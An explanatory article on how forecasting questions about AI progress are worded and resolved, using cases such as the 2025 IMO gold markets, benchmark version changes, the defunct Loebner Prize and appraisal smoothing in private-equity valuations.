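Coordinators of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) graded and certified the Google model's answers using the same criteria as for the students' answers, Google DeepMind (2025) reported. OpenAI didn't enter the competition, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Instead, it ran its model on the problems itself, under exam conditions, and three former IMO medallists graded the proofs, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance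 on the International Math Olympiad*.

Several platforms had questions open about an AI gold medal, and the two results affected them very differently.

| Question | What had to happen | After the July results |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, short version | An AI wins gold | Resolved Yes |
| Manifold, main market | Either of two named people acknowledges that an AI has succeeded | Resolved Yes |
| Manifold, public access | An AI that some outsiders can use earns gold | Resolved No |
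| Metaculus | An open-source AI wins gold | Stayed open |
| Polymarket | An AI gets gold, with two AI challenge websites as the source | Yes shares last recorded at 0.1 cents |

The short version of the question, *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, resolved Yes. Both models reached the score that earns a student a gold medal, although strictly speaking no AI won one.

The main market grew out of a disagreement between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. They had started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. Its rules required developers to release the AI as open source before the contest began. Yudkowsky called that requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a prediction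 false even though the ability existed, so he forecast the ability instead.

Polymarket's contract supports his point. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* reproduces its first sentence, under which the market resolves Yes if "any AI" wins a gold medal by the end of 2025. But the contract lists the Grand Challenge and a similar prize, the AIMO, as its resolution sources. Google's and OpenAI's models weren't open source, and the last trades on record put No at 99.9 cents. The contract drew about a million dollars in trading, and anyone who relied on its first sentence would have bet on the wrong side.

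The condition also misled people who read only the prices. Before the contest, a trader on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noticed that real-money markets were at about 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another suggested that the lower price was probably for an open-source AI. After the results, *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) commented that prediction markets had thought a gold unlikely. Part of that apparent pessimism was probably doubt that a winner would publish its model.

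Polymarket reused the rule for 2026, with the same wording and the same two sources. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* records trades in Yes at 82 cents. Traders may have expected an open-source winner or a more lenient resolver, and the price alone is not enough to tell which. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) at least puts the open-source condition in its headline.

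Before the 2025 contest, Christiano dealt with the other conditions in a comment on the main Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. An AI could write its proofs in a formal language or in ordinary prose, but it would get no credit for partly solved problems. It had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours. The time limit mattered because Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard in 2024 but had needed up to three days for some problems, as Willison notes.

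Christiano also defined "built before the IMO". The software had to be written, the computers had to exist, and someone had to have chosen the version and settings for the attempt. Otherwise a company could run a hundred systems and report whichever one won. He doubted that many of these cases would come up, but self-grading did. He had written that he expected companies to grade their own work and would accept their conclusion if it looked defensible, so OpenAI's result wasn't disqualified for being unofficial. The market resolved Yes with his confirmation.

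Months earlier, traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had disagreed about whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems, if it had never seen them. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", and Christiano of an AI built before the contest. Christiano ruled that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. By contrast, a similar Metaculus question about the informatics Olympiad, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), must have counted a run on an earlier year's problems, because it resolved to February 3, 2025, months before that year's contest.

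When a question's headline and purpose differ, traders can dispute the resolution. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved No on July 29, and a trader objected, citing a paper that reported better results from a publicly available model with clever prompting. The question's author replied that the researchers had given the model hints, and that one could just as well paste in the solutions and ask the model to repeat them. That reply is reasonable, but the criteria had no rule about prompting.

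The author was less concerned with public access than with keeping information about the problems from reaching the AI. The author had explained this aim months earlier, and had wondered whether it would have been better to ask if the AI would produce its solutions on July 16 and 17. A private model that took the exam on those days would have achieved that aim without meeting the question's criteria.

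Even the questions that resolved Yes may not have measured what people wanted to know. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Christiano had already thought that an AI limited to certain kinds of problem could win gold in the 10–20% of years when those kinds came up. The answer therefore depended partly on which problems the organisers chose, and clarifying the rules on grading or time limits would not have changed that.

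### The Starbucks order

Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) was part of a yearly forecasting contest Metaculus runs with the blog Astral Codex Ten. The question was whether people in the United States could order Starbucks delivery through one of several "major AI interfaces" before 2026. Metaculus opened it on January 10, 2025, and annulled it on January 30, eleven months before it was due to close. About 1,300 people had forecast, and the community's probability was 75%.

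Whatever led to the annulment, "able to order" in the headline has no obvious threshold, a problem shared by many questions about AI agents. An agent that can operate a web browser can in principle order from any delivery website, but it might succeed only half the time, need the user to log in and pay, or be available only on an expensive subscription. Two forecasters who agree completely about what AI will be able to do could still answer 20% and 95%, if the first takes the phrase to require a Starbucks button inside a chatbot and the second thinks a single successful delivery is enough.

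A question like this needs a test that someone can carry out. For example, three people with ordinary paid accounts could each ask the AI to order a named drink to a US address on a fixed date. The question would resolve Yes if at least two drinks arrived and nobody had done more than log in and approve the payment. This also removes the trivial pathway, because the asker arranges the attempt instead of waiting for a company to announce one.

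### Ambiguity and misalignment

All of these repairs make the criteria longer and stricter, which leaves a resolver less room to follow the question's intent, even when the text gives an answer that nobody wanted. Gil distinguishes ambiguous questions from misaligned ones, whose criteria may be clear but miss what the asker cares about. Gil thinks some ambiguity can help when misalignment is likely and forecasters trust the resolver.

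Christiano faced this choice in a second forecast. Because a gold medal could come from a lucky set of problems, he also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem. He would have preferred to choose that problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. Problem 6 would usually count as the hardest, but problem 3 would replace it for certain combinations of topics.

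Readers soon found weaknesses. Problems that are hard for students can be easy for machines, and one commenter pointed to problem 3 from 2005, which has a one-line proof with the right software. Such a problem could have counted as the hardest under the procedure in a year when problem 6 was geometry. Christiano agreed that this was plausible and was prepared to lose credit on what he considered a technicality. He also mentioned the alternative of asking someone who didn't yet know the AI's results to pick the problem that looked hardest for a machine. This is a good compromise for many AI questions because the judge can use common sense without being able to favour a particular outcome.

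How much discretion the criteria should leave depends on how reliably the resolver follows the asker's purpose. Suppose strict criteria would give an answer contrary to that purpose in 10% of cases, while looser criteria would leave 15% of cases to the resolver and get the rest right. If the resolver follows the purpose in 80% of those cases, the looser criteria go wrong only 3% of the time. If the resolver follows it in only a third of them, the looser criteria go wrong 10% of the time, as often as the strict ones.

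This calculation leaves out the forecasters, who now have to predict how the resolver will rule as well as the event. Gil expects that to add little difficulty if the purpose is obvious and the resolver is trustworthy, because they can forecast the purpose. Otherwise, risk-averse forecasters may stay away, and those drawn by the subject may lose interest.

Private bettors can combine strict criteria with a trusted judge more easily than a platform can. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* uses Metaculus's conditions without the open-source requirement and names a person to settle any disagreement between the two sides.

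### Remedies

A question writer can begin with one sentence on what the question is meant to find out. The writer should also state how much weight that sentence has, for instance that it settles cases the criteria don't cover but never overrides them. If the original text of the public-access question had included its aim, forecasters would have known from the start that hints were likely to disqualify a result.

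Each entry in the AI Forecasting Dictionary has a definition, examples and non-examples. According to the Dictionary's *Guidelines*, a question writer adopts the definitions by adding a tag with a version number, and marks any term used in a different sense with a "^". A tag without a number refers to the latest stable release, so the meaning of a term can change after people have forecast. Links should go to archived copies, which preserve what forecasters could see at the time.

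Shared definitions make questions comparable, but readers can easily skip a link to them. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* advises against criteria that depend on another Metaculus question, because this hides complexity. It suggests repeating the text instead, since people who reread the terms may notice ambiguities. Writers can do both by copying the full definition from a shared glossary into the criteria.

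The checklist also rules out questions that depend on whether someone says particular words, unless those words are formal or well-defined terms. One of its examples of a bad question is when the losing candidate in the 2020 US presidential election would concede. People under pressure to make a statement often choose vague language, and forecasters then argue over whether it was close enough. "Will OpenAI announce that it has achieved AGI?" has the same flaw. Anyone can check a quotation, but the company could say that it has built "something most people would call AGI".

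Other rules on the list are easy to apply to AI questions. Dates should be absolute, so "within two years of this question opening" becomes a calendar date. Prices ten or more years away should usually account for inflation, which would affect a threshold for the cost of training a model. The headline should claim neither more nor less than the criteria, a rule that Polymarket's 2025 Olympiad contract would have failed. Writers should also remove complicating details that don't make the question more insightful.

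A question writer can list the ways the event could almost happen and decide in advance how each would resolve. For an Olympiad question, these include a company grading its own model, a result that appears months later, and a model that succeeds on one of many attempts. Manifold's more detailed question on the 2025 contest covered late results by requiring a reliable report within a month. Its author explained that this left enough time to publish results while limiting the chance that the solutions would get into the training data. Stating the reason helps a resolver decide what to do if a report arrives a day late. Anything not on the list can fall under a default, usually No.

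Writers are poor judges of their own wording, so someone else should test it. Gil reports that Polymarket offered bounties of hundreds of dollars for finding flaws in criteria. FutureSearch recommends a cheaper check for AI forecasters, which is to collect some trial forecasts with written reasons. If the reasons are mostly about what the question means, the criteria need more work.

Some concepts are too broad for any single definition. Gil suggests asking about several precise proxies instead, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, has done. For AI's mathematical ability, the proxies could be an officially graded gold, a gold by an open-source model and a solution to the problem a blind judge considers hardest.

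If one proxy is a stricter version of another, readers can also divide its forecast by the other's to get a conditional probability. Suppose the same forecasters give a 70% chance that an AI will win gold and a 30% chance that an open-source AI will. Their forecasts imply a 30/70 = 43% chance that an open-source AI wins if any AI does. Readers can then see how much the open-source condition lowers the forecast, which Polymarket's single price didn't show. Forecasters have limited time, though, so adding questions may leave less for each.

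## Sources that lag, change or shut down

A proxy's source has to keep working until the question resolves. The source can publish late, revise published figures, change its method, reach the top of its scale, or stop publishing. The criteria need a separate clause for each of these faults.

### How much a late source understates

A source that is three months late shows the world as it was three months ago. That hardly matters for a quantity that changes slowly, but some measures of AI grow exponentially. If a quantity doubles every *D* months and the source is *L* months late, then

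current value / reported value = 2^(*L*/*D*)

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if the reported time horizon is three months old, the current one is 2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8 times as long. The table gives this ratio for other lags and for growth half as fast.

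| Lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 10.1 | 3.2 |

When a source lags, reading it later is safer than lowering the threshold to compensate, because it requires knowing only the lag. If the lag is three months, someone who wants to know about December 31 can read the source on March 31. They could instead test whether the time horizon has reached 24 hours by setting the threshold at a reported 13.5 hours, but the right adjustment depends on the doubling time, which may change while the question is open.

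On a yes/no question, a lag in the source shortens the period in which an event can count. An event with a 5% chance of happening each month has a 46% chance of happening within a year. If the source is three months late and the criteria count only what it shows by the deadline, the event has to happen in the first nine months, which lowers the chance of a Yes to 37%. The source then misses 20% of the events, which is the false-negative rate *b* in the earlier formula. On a four-month question, the same lag lowers the chance of a Yes from 19% to 5%, and the source misses 73% of the events. Short questions therefore need prompt sources more than long ones do.

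Some sources lag even when they publish on schedule. Private-equity valuations depend partly on earlier valuations, and adoption surveys describe the weeks when people answered them.

### Revised figures

A source can also publish promptly and change the figure later. Metaculus allows a question to resolve on initial results and resolve again if the final results differ, which suits elections because the first call is rarely wrong. A market can't easily change a resolution after it has paid the winners, so its criteria have to specify whether the first figure or a later one counts.

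The choice matters most when the figure is close to the threshold. Suppose revisions are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two points. If the first figure clears the threshold by one point, the revision has a 31% chance of reversing the answer. If it clears the threshold by five points, the chance is under 1%.

A contest can revise its results by disqualifying an entrant. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize winner in the 2025 ARC Prize competition* excluded the scores of disqualified models, and its closing date would move if the contest was postponed.

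### Changed methods

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning state from one request to the next, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang and OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI highlights the higher score in its announcement. If ARC Prize switched its standard harness while a forecasting question was open, the official score could rise by 37 points without any new model.

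METR's November report uses new, harder tasks and gives public models time horizons of up to 27 hours on them. Suppose a question from 2025 asks whether METR will report a time horizon of at least 24 hours by the end of 2026. If any METR figure counts, the answer is Yes. If only the tasks in use in 2025 count, the answer could be No, or there may be no answer because METR has stopped running new models on them. The resolver could also annul the question on the grounds that the writer assumed the method would not change.

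Criteria can sometimes convert results on the new version of a task set to the old scale, using models tested on both. If a model has a time horizon of 8 hours on the old tasks and 10 hours on the new ones, the ratio is 0.8. A horizon of 27 hours on the new tasks then corresponds to about 22 on the old, which would not reach a 24-hour threshold set on the old tasks. This works best when several models were tested on both versions and their ratios are similar. It is unreliable for models far stronger than those, and such models are usually the reason new tasks were introduced.

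FrontierMath has the same problem. The Metaculus question about Tier 4 resolved at 40% for the end of April 2026, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the second version of that tier. If the April score came from the first version, the two figures alone don't show how much of the increase came from better models. A revision can raise scores by correcting mistakes in the answer key. If 8% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores about 92% and can't reach a 95% threshold until someone corrects those answers. A revision can also lower scores, such as by replacing problems that have leaked into training data.

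The Polymarket contract on a 90% FrontierMath score doesn't mention versions, so the resolver has to decide how to handle them. Manifold's market accepts an updated Tier 4 of comparable difficulty, so its resolver only has to judge comparability. Rounding can also matter. OpenAI's announcement gives the score as 98%, while AGI Society cites OpenAI's figure as 97.6%, so a question with a 98% threshold would need to specify which figure to use.

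### Benchmarks at the top of their scale

When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Fourteen months later, Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between strong models.

A saturated benchmark can still settle whether a model will pass 90%, but it is much less useful for asking how good the best model will be. On a later Metaculus question about the highest score on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027, the community's median was 96.5%, and the middle half of its probability lay between 94.4% and 98.3%. On a test with 50 problems, that range would span about two problems. Forecasters who expect modest progress will enter nearly the same number as those who expect a great leap.

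Saturation also makes a benchmark more likely to change or shut down, because its owner has a reason to revise or retire the test once models reach the top scores. If the best score has risen from 5% to 60% in a year, the writer of a question that runs for three more years should probably use a different source, or specify from the start what will replace the benchmark.

### The prize that lapsed

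A Metaculus question with about 1,800 forecasters has depended on a defunct prize for nearly seven years. In that question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked when a single system would meet four criteria. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces an early version of those criteria.

| Ability | What the system must do | What could hold up a resolution |
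|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | The contest no longer exists |
| Language | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to | Little, since comparable data sets also count |
| Mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | The early version allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
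| Games | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Someone has to run the attempt |

The Loebner Prize was a Turing test contest for chatbots, in which judges talked to a person and a machine and tried to tell which was which. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a May 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the rules from archived pages. The 2018 final had four judges, four chatbots and four humans. In each of four rounds, a judge questioned one chatbot and one human by text for 25 minutes, and a chatbot that fooled half the judges would win silver. None came close. The organisers held the contest once more in 2019, without judges, and then discontinued it. The Metaculus question opened in January 2020, after the last contest.

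The old rules also don't fit the word "reliably". Even if a chatbot were so good that the judges could only guess, it would fool at least two of the four with a probability of only 11/16, or 69%, and would pass three contests in a row only 32% of the time. The post adds that a contestant has to hide some of its abilities, because a person asked for the population of Norway would rarely know the exact figure. A standard chatbot would fail for that reason alone unless someone adapted it for the test.

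Two related Metaculus questions fared differently after the Loebner Prize ended because of their wording. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended on the prize awarding that medal for passing the Turing test. It opened two years after the last contest, attracted five forecasters, whose median was July 2031, and resolved Ambiguous. "Never" was probably the right answer, but nobody could rule out a revival. The weakly general AI question could stay open because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the prize. Its first criterion links to Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which by December 2024 had closed with 791 forecasters and a forecast of 60%, and was awaiting resolution.

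The weakly general AI question requires one system to meet all four criteria. That system must also be integrated enough to explain its SAT reasoning, for instance, or describe its progress in the Atari game. According to Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update*, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four criteria as met in February 2026, with only the Atari game left. But he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, so his count doesn't show that any one system met all three.

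A later model could probably do more of this at once, but someone has to test it. AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence, but the only evidence it lists for Turing's imitation game comes from earlier GPT models. The question can also resolve on a confident, credible statement from developers that their system meets the criteria. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close in September 2026 when he said of AGI, "I do think we're there," but he named no test, so his remark doesn't address the four criteria.

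The forecasters seem to be waiting for someone to settle the question. In October 2025, their median was October 17, 2027. By June 2026 it had moved to June 23, 2028, with a quarter of the probability before mid-November 2026 and a quarter after March 2032. Both medians were about two years away, although AI had improved in the meantime. Later in 2026 the question was still open, and the median had moved back to September 3, 2027. That date partly reflects when forecasters expect somebody to run an old-fashioned chatbot contest or the resolver to accept a substitute, as well as when they expect AI to have these abilities.

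Metaculus has since dropped the limit on SAT exams in the training data. Only developers could check whether a model met it, and they rarely publish their training data in that much detail. The change made the question easier to resolve, but it also loosened the criteria after people had already made forecasts.

### A source that declines to comment

The North Korean missile contract failed although its source, the US Department of Defense, was still operating and presumably knew the answer. Gil quotes Tradesports spokesman Matt Bonner as saying that the exchange repeatedly sought direct confirmation but that the department refused to make a statement.

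Bonner defended the No resolution by arguing that the confirming source was part of what people were trading, and that traders had a duty to know the rules before placing an order. That reading of the contract is hard to fault. Gil doesn't think the choice of source was obviously wrong either, since the department's reports usually follow real launches. But the rule didn't say what would happen if the department stayed silent. It could have said that if the department did not comment within 14 days, a statement from the South Korean or Japanese defence ministry would count instead.

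AI companies may also refuse to comment, particularly on models they haven't released. If a question depends on a company's confirmation, its resolution criteria should specify whether a refusal resolves the question as No, sends the resolver to a second source or annuls the question.

### Which date counts

Late publication causes the most problems when the criteria don't say which date has to fall before the deadline. For example, a question might ask whether an AI model will reach 90% on a benchmark by the end of the year without saying whether the score must be achieved or published by then.

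| Clock | Date in this example | Answer if this date counts |
|---|---|---|
| Event: a model reaches 90% in a test run | December 28 | Yes |
| Deadline | December 31 | |
| First report: the company announces the score | January 3 | No |
| Official publication: the benchmark's owner lists it | January 20 | No |
| Settlement: the platform resolves the question | February 2 | No |

For questions about when something will happen, Metaculus uses the date the criteria were met, even if it decides the question much later. If a source gives only a period, Metaculus uses the midpoint by default, so a January unemployment report would count as January 15. The weakly general AI question uses the date when someone first publicly described the system that later qualified. If the resolver decides in 2028 that a 2026 model met all four criteria, the answer will be a date in 2026, and people who forecast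 the date of the decision will score badly.

In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) studied how early Polymarket prices move before an event. From 3,686 markets on geopolitical conflicts, they identified 256 unscheduled events that had happened, such as strikes and ceasefires. They dated each event by the first public report that met its market's rule, not by settlement, because the settlement delay depends on Polymarket's dispute process.

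Finding that report was difficult even for major news. An AI agent searched the web twice for each event, and the two searches agreed to within five minutes only about half the time. When they disagreed, a third search decided. The researchers dropped 47 events because the times still differed by more than six hours or conflicted with the market, and one more because its question was phrased in the negative, which left 208. On the markets they could check, judging each deadline by the first report matched Polymarket's answer in 345 of 351 cases. For events that reach the news within hours, using the first report instead of settlement therefore rarely changes the outcome. It would probably matter more for AI benchmarks, whose owners can take weeks to list a result.

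The study also found that prices say much less about when an event will happen than about whether it will. One week before the United States struck Iran on February 28, 2026, the contract for a strike by that day traded at 20 cents, the one for March 31 at 63 cents and the one for December 31 at 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely that year but unlikely that week. Fan and colleagues call such a set of contracts a deadline ladder. They divide each price into two parts:

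P(event by an earlier deadline) = P(event by the last deadline) × P(event by the earlier deadline, if it happens by the last)

For February 28, this gives 0.75 × 0.27 = 0.20. Across 282 ladders, prices added 0.25 bits of information per day about whether the event would happen, compared with a forecast from past frequencies. They added 0.04 bits about when it would happen, compared with a forecast that spread the same probability evenly over the remaining days. Timing made up about an eighth of the information. The true share may be smaller, because the uncertainty interval for the timing gain includes zero.

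This makes it more important to choose which date counts, since a few weeks' delay near a deadline can reverse the answer in the period that traders find hardest to predict. One day before an event, the median price was 10 cents for contracts that expired within a day after it and 78 cents for those with at least 90 days left. Differences in the kinds of events could explain some of that gap, but among 72 events with several deadlines, the median price was still 43 cents for the nearest deadline and 72 cents for the farthest.

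Scheduled events were far easier to forecast. One day ahead, the main contract was at 50 cents or more for all 51 central-bank decisions examined, but for only 56% of the geopolitical events. Central banks often signal their decisions, so the schedule alone doesn't explain the gap. Still, asking "What will the top score be on July 1?" instead of "Will a model pass 90% before July?" removes one source of error.

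A ladder also helps readers allow for a source that publishes late. If results appear three months after the event, a contract on publication by March 31 is roughly a forecast of the event by December 31. To estimate chances between deadlines, Fan and colleagues assume that an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each day. The February 28 and March 31 prices for the Iran strike imply 80% and 37% chances of no strike by those dates. Using only those two prices, the chance of no strike by mid-March would be √(0.80 × 0.37) = 54%, so the chance of a strike by then would be 46%.

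### Clauses for unreliable sources

Resolution criteria can prevent most problems with late sources by setting a deadline for the event and a later deadline for the source to report it. For example, the criteria might read, "Resolves Yes if a model released by December 31, 2027 scores at least 90%, according to results that the benchmark's owner publishes by March 31, 2028."

The three months after the deadline are a grace period, and its length should depend on how long the source usually takes to publish. If delays average one month and follow an exponential distribution, a three-month grace period covers 95% of events that happen on the last day and a larger share of earlier ones. Forecasters have to wait longer for their scores, which is a real drawback on a short question. The writer should also decide whether the test run itself must happen before the deadline. Otherwise a company could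 take a model from December, run it with a better harness in February and change the resolution from No to Yes.

For a benchmark, the criteria should fix the version, the harness and the number of attempts. If the owner might abandon that version, the criteria should also include a fallback. The Winograd criterion, for example, accepts any comparable data set on which people score at least 90%. This is more useful than "or a similar benchmark" because the resolver can check the human score.

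The criteria also need to state which revision counts. "The first figure published" gives a quick answer, while "the figure shown on March 31" allows time for corrections. Either works if the resolver keeps a snapshot, a dated copy of the page in a public archive. Fan and colleagues told their search agent to check whether a page had changed since publication, and not to trust a time in a screenshot unless it could establish the time zone. A resolver should make the same checks and save the page at the hour the criteria name. On Metaculus, dates are in Coordinated Universal Time unless the question names another zone.

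If nobody can repair a question, it may need a successor. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) describes the required test and doesn't depend on a prize. In October 2025, its estimate was May 10, 2029, about a year and a half later than the median for the weakly general AI question, even though that question also requires three other abilities. Forecasters apparently expected a resolver to accept an easier Turing test for the weakly general AI question.

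### Replacing a source or annulling the question

When a question's source is defunct or obsolete, Metaculus looks for a functional equivalent by default. The question writer can prevent this by stating either that the question resolves Ambiguous if the source disappears or that it tracks that source regardless of what others publish.

Replacing a source saves forecasters' work and usually keeps the question close to the underlying event. But people forecast on the named source, and the resolver often chooses the substitute when it is already clear what each candidate would show. To replace the Loebner Prize, for example, a resolver could accept a two-minute online guessing game or insist on a 25-minute test with expert judges. A chatbot might pass the first and fail the second, so the resolver's choice of test would decide the answer. If no close equivalent exists, annulling the question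 is fairer.

Annulling a question when its source closes distorts forecasts if the source is more likely to close under one outcome, as when a benchmark's owner retires it because models do well. Naming a successor source in advance avoids this. If none was named, the platform can ask someone who hasn't seen the candidate sources' results to pick the replacement.

If a question's criteria turn out to be flawed, another option Gil describes is to close it to new forecasts, score it later on its original terms and open a new question with better criteria. This suits a benchmark that changes its method but still publishes the old figures. It doesn't help if the source has vanished.

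Writers sometimes fall back on the last published figure: "If the leaderboard closes, the question resolves Yes if the last score was at least 90%, and is otherwise annulled." Under this clause, the question cannot resolve No once the leaderboard closes. The clause should either resolve the question No when the last score is below 90%, or name a second source for the remaining months.

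## Appraisal smoothing in private equity

Waiting for a late source works if the figure reflects the value on the date in the question. Private-equity valuations often don't, because valuers start from the previous valuation and adjust it. Economists call this appraisal smoothing. Fund managers also have reasons to adjust in their own favour, so the same number can be both stale and gamed. Researchers can compare the valuations with sale prices when managers eventually sell the companies.

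### Who sets the value of a fund

A private-equity fund raises money from investors such as pension funds, buys companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange, and tries to sell them at a profit. Buyout funds mostly buy control of established companies, while venture funds buy stakes in young ones. A fund usually lasts at least ten years, and until it has sold everything, its reported performance depends partly on its net asset value (NAV), an estimate of what its remaining holdings are worth.

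The fund's manager normally reports this figure every quarter. Brown, Gredil and Kaplan explain in *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?* (2016) that outside valuers and auditors play a growing part but rely on data from companies the fund owns. Before 2009, US managers could often leave a company at its purchase price. Accounting rules now require a quarterly estimate of fair value, which still involves judgement.

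One common way to value a private company is to multiply its earnings by a ratio taken from similar listed companies. Suppose a company earns 10 million dollars a year and owes 40 million. At eight times earnings, the business is worth 80 million and the fund's shares are worth 40 million. At ten times earnings, the shares are worth 60 million, so a 25% increase in a debatable ratio raises the reported value by half.

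Nobody trades these companies daily, so there is no market price to check the manager's valuations against. Investors do sometimes sell their stakes in a fund, and Mercer Capital, a valuation firm, cites discounts to NAV of between 7% and 19% from 2015 to 2025, averaging 12%. These sale prices are only a weak check, because the discount reflects the difficulty of reselling a stake as well as any exaggeration in the NAV.

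### How smoothing hides a fall

The simplest model of smoothing is a weighted average:

reported value = *w* × true value + (1 − *w*) × last reported value

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1. At 1 the valuer ignores the past, and at 0 the valuer never updates. Suppose *w* is 0.4 and the true value of a fund falls from 100 to 70 and stays there.

| Quarters after the fall | True value | Reported value | Reported fall |
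|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before) | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 70 | 88.0 | 12% |
| 2 | 70 | 80.8 | 19% |
| 3 | 70 | 76.5 | 24% |
| 4 | 70 | 73.9 | 26% |

A question on whether the reported value will be down more than 20% within two quarters resolves No, although the fund has lost 30%. In general,

reported fall after *n* quarters = true fall × [1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ]

If the value recovers after one quarter, the reported figure drops to 88, rises to 92.8 the next quarter and never comes near the threshold. A smoothed source therefore never shows the 70, whereas a source that publishes three months late eventually would.

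Smoothing also makes a fund look less volatile than it is. If true returns have variance *σ*² and are independent from quarter to quarter, then, to a good approximation,

reported return = *w* × true return + (1 − *w*) × last reported return

Let *s*² be the long-run variance of reported returns. The true return is independent of the last reported one, so their variances add:

*s*² = *w*²*σ*² + (1 − *w*)²*s*²

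Solving for the ratio gives *s*²/*σ*² = *w*²/[1 − (1 − *w*)²] = *w*/(2 − *w*). With *w* = 0.4 the ratio is 0.25, so the standard deviation of reported returns is half that of true returns.

This matters a lot for questions about large moves. If true quarterly returns are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10%, the chance of a fall of more than 20% in one quarter is about 1 in 44, compared with about 1 in 32,000 in the reported figures.

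### Recovering the true value

Anyone who knows *w* can run the model backwards:

true value = [reported value − (1 − *w*) × last reported value] / *w*

The first reported figure after the fall gives (88 − 0.6 × 100)/0.4 = 70, which is correct. But the answer depends heavily on *w*. A reported fall of 12% implies a true fall of 40% if *w* is 0.3, but only 24% if *w* is 0.5.

The UK property body IPF gives the same correction for returns, using *k* for 1 − *w*:

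true return = (reported return − *k* × last reported return) / (1 − *k*)

IPF describes *k* as the weight on new market evidence, but the formula only works if *k* is the weight on the old valuation. Someone who followed the description would enter 0.4 instead of 0.6 and calculate a fall of 20% instead of 30%.

Most of this theory comes from commercial property, where *Smoothing in Appraisal-Based Returns* (Geltner, 1991) set out formal models and ways to estimate them. The easiest way to estimate *w* is from the reported returns. In the model, if true returns are unpredictable, the correlation between one quarter's reported return and the next is 1 − *w*, so a correlation of 0.6 implies that *w* is 0.4. But if true property prices rise or fall for several quarters in a row, the method treats the trend as smoothing and removes it.

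Geltner (1993), in *Estimating Market Values from Appraised Values without Assuming an Efficient Market*, avoided the efficient-market assumption by modelling how the reported index arises from market values. His estimates, however, are only as good as his model of the valuers' behaviour.

Mila Getmansky, Andrew Lo and Igor Makarov proposed a more flexible model in 2004, in which each reported return is a weighted average of the current true return and a few earlier ones:

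reported return = *θ*₀ × this quarter's true return + *θ*₁ × last quarter's + *θ*₂ × the one before

The weights add up to 1, so any change in value eventually appears in full in reported returns. Analysts estimate the weights from the correlations between reported returns, then work backwards to the true returns. This too requires true returns to be unpredictable and the weights to stay constant.

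The choice of model can change how a forecasting question resolves. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the lasting 30% loss again appears as a 12% fall after one quarter, but the reported value is down about 23% after two, so the question about a 20% fall would resolve Yes.

In a 2025 critique, Gohs doubts that anyone can recover past market values reliably, because several sources of error overlap and change over time. He adds that many of the proposed methods amount to the same simple correction. Hoesli and colleagues add a filter to stop the correction from producing extreme values. These methods can reasonably show that a fund is riskier than it looks, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a threshold was crossed in a particular quarter.

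### How stale the valuations are

US mutual funds that own shares in private start-ups must disclose what they think the shares are worth. *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* (Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, 2019) collected these valuations for 230 securities of 135 companies, held by 204 funds between 2010 and 2016. The price changed once every 2.5 quarters on average, and 48.6% of quarterly returns were exactly zero.

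Most of the movement in valuations came when a company sold new shares. Across 59 such funding rounds, the new price averaged 51.1% above the previous round's. At the end of the quarter after a round, funds valued almost 60% of the older securities at exactly the new price, although the newer shares often carried better terms.

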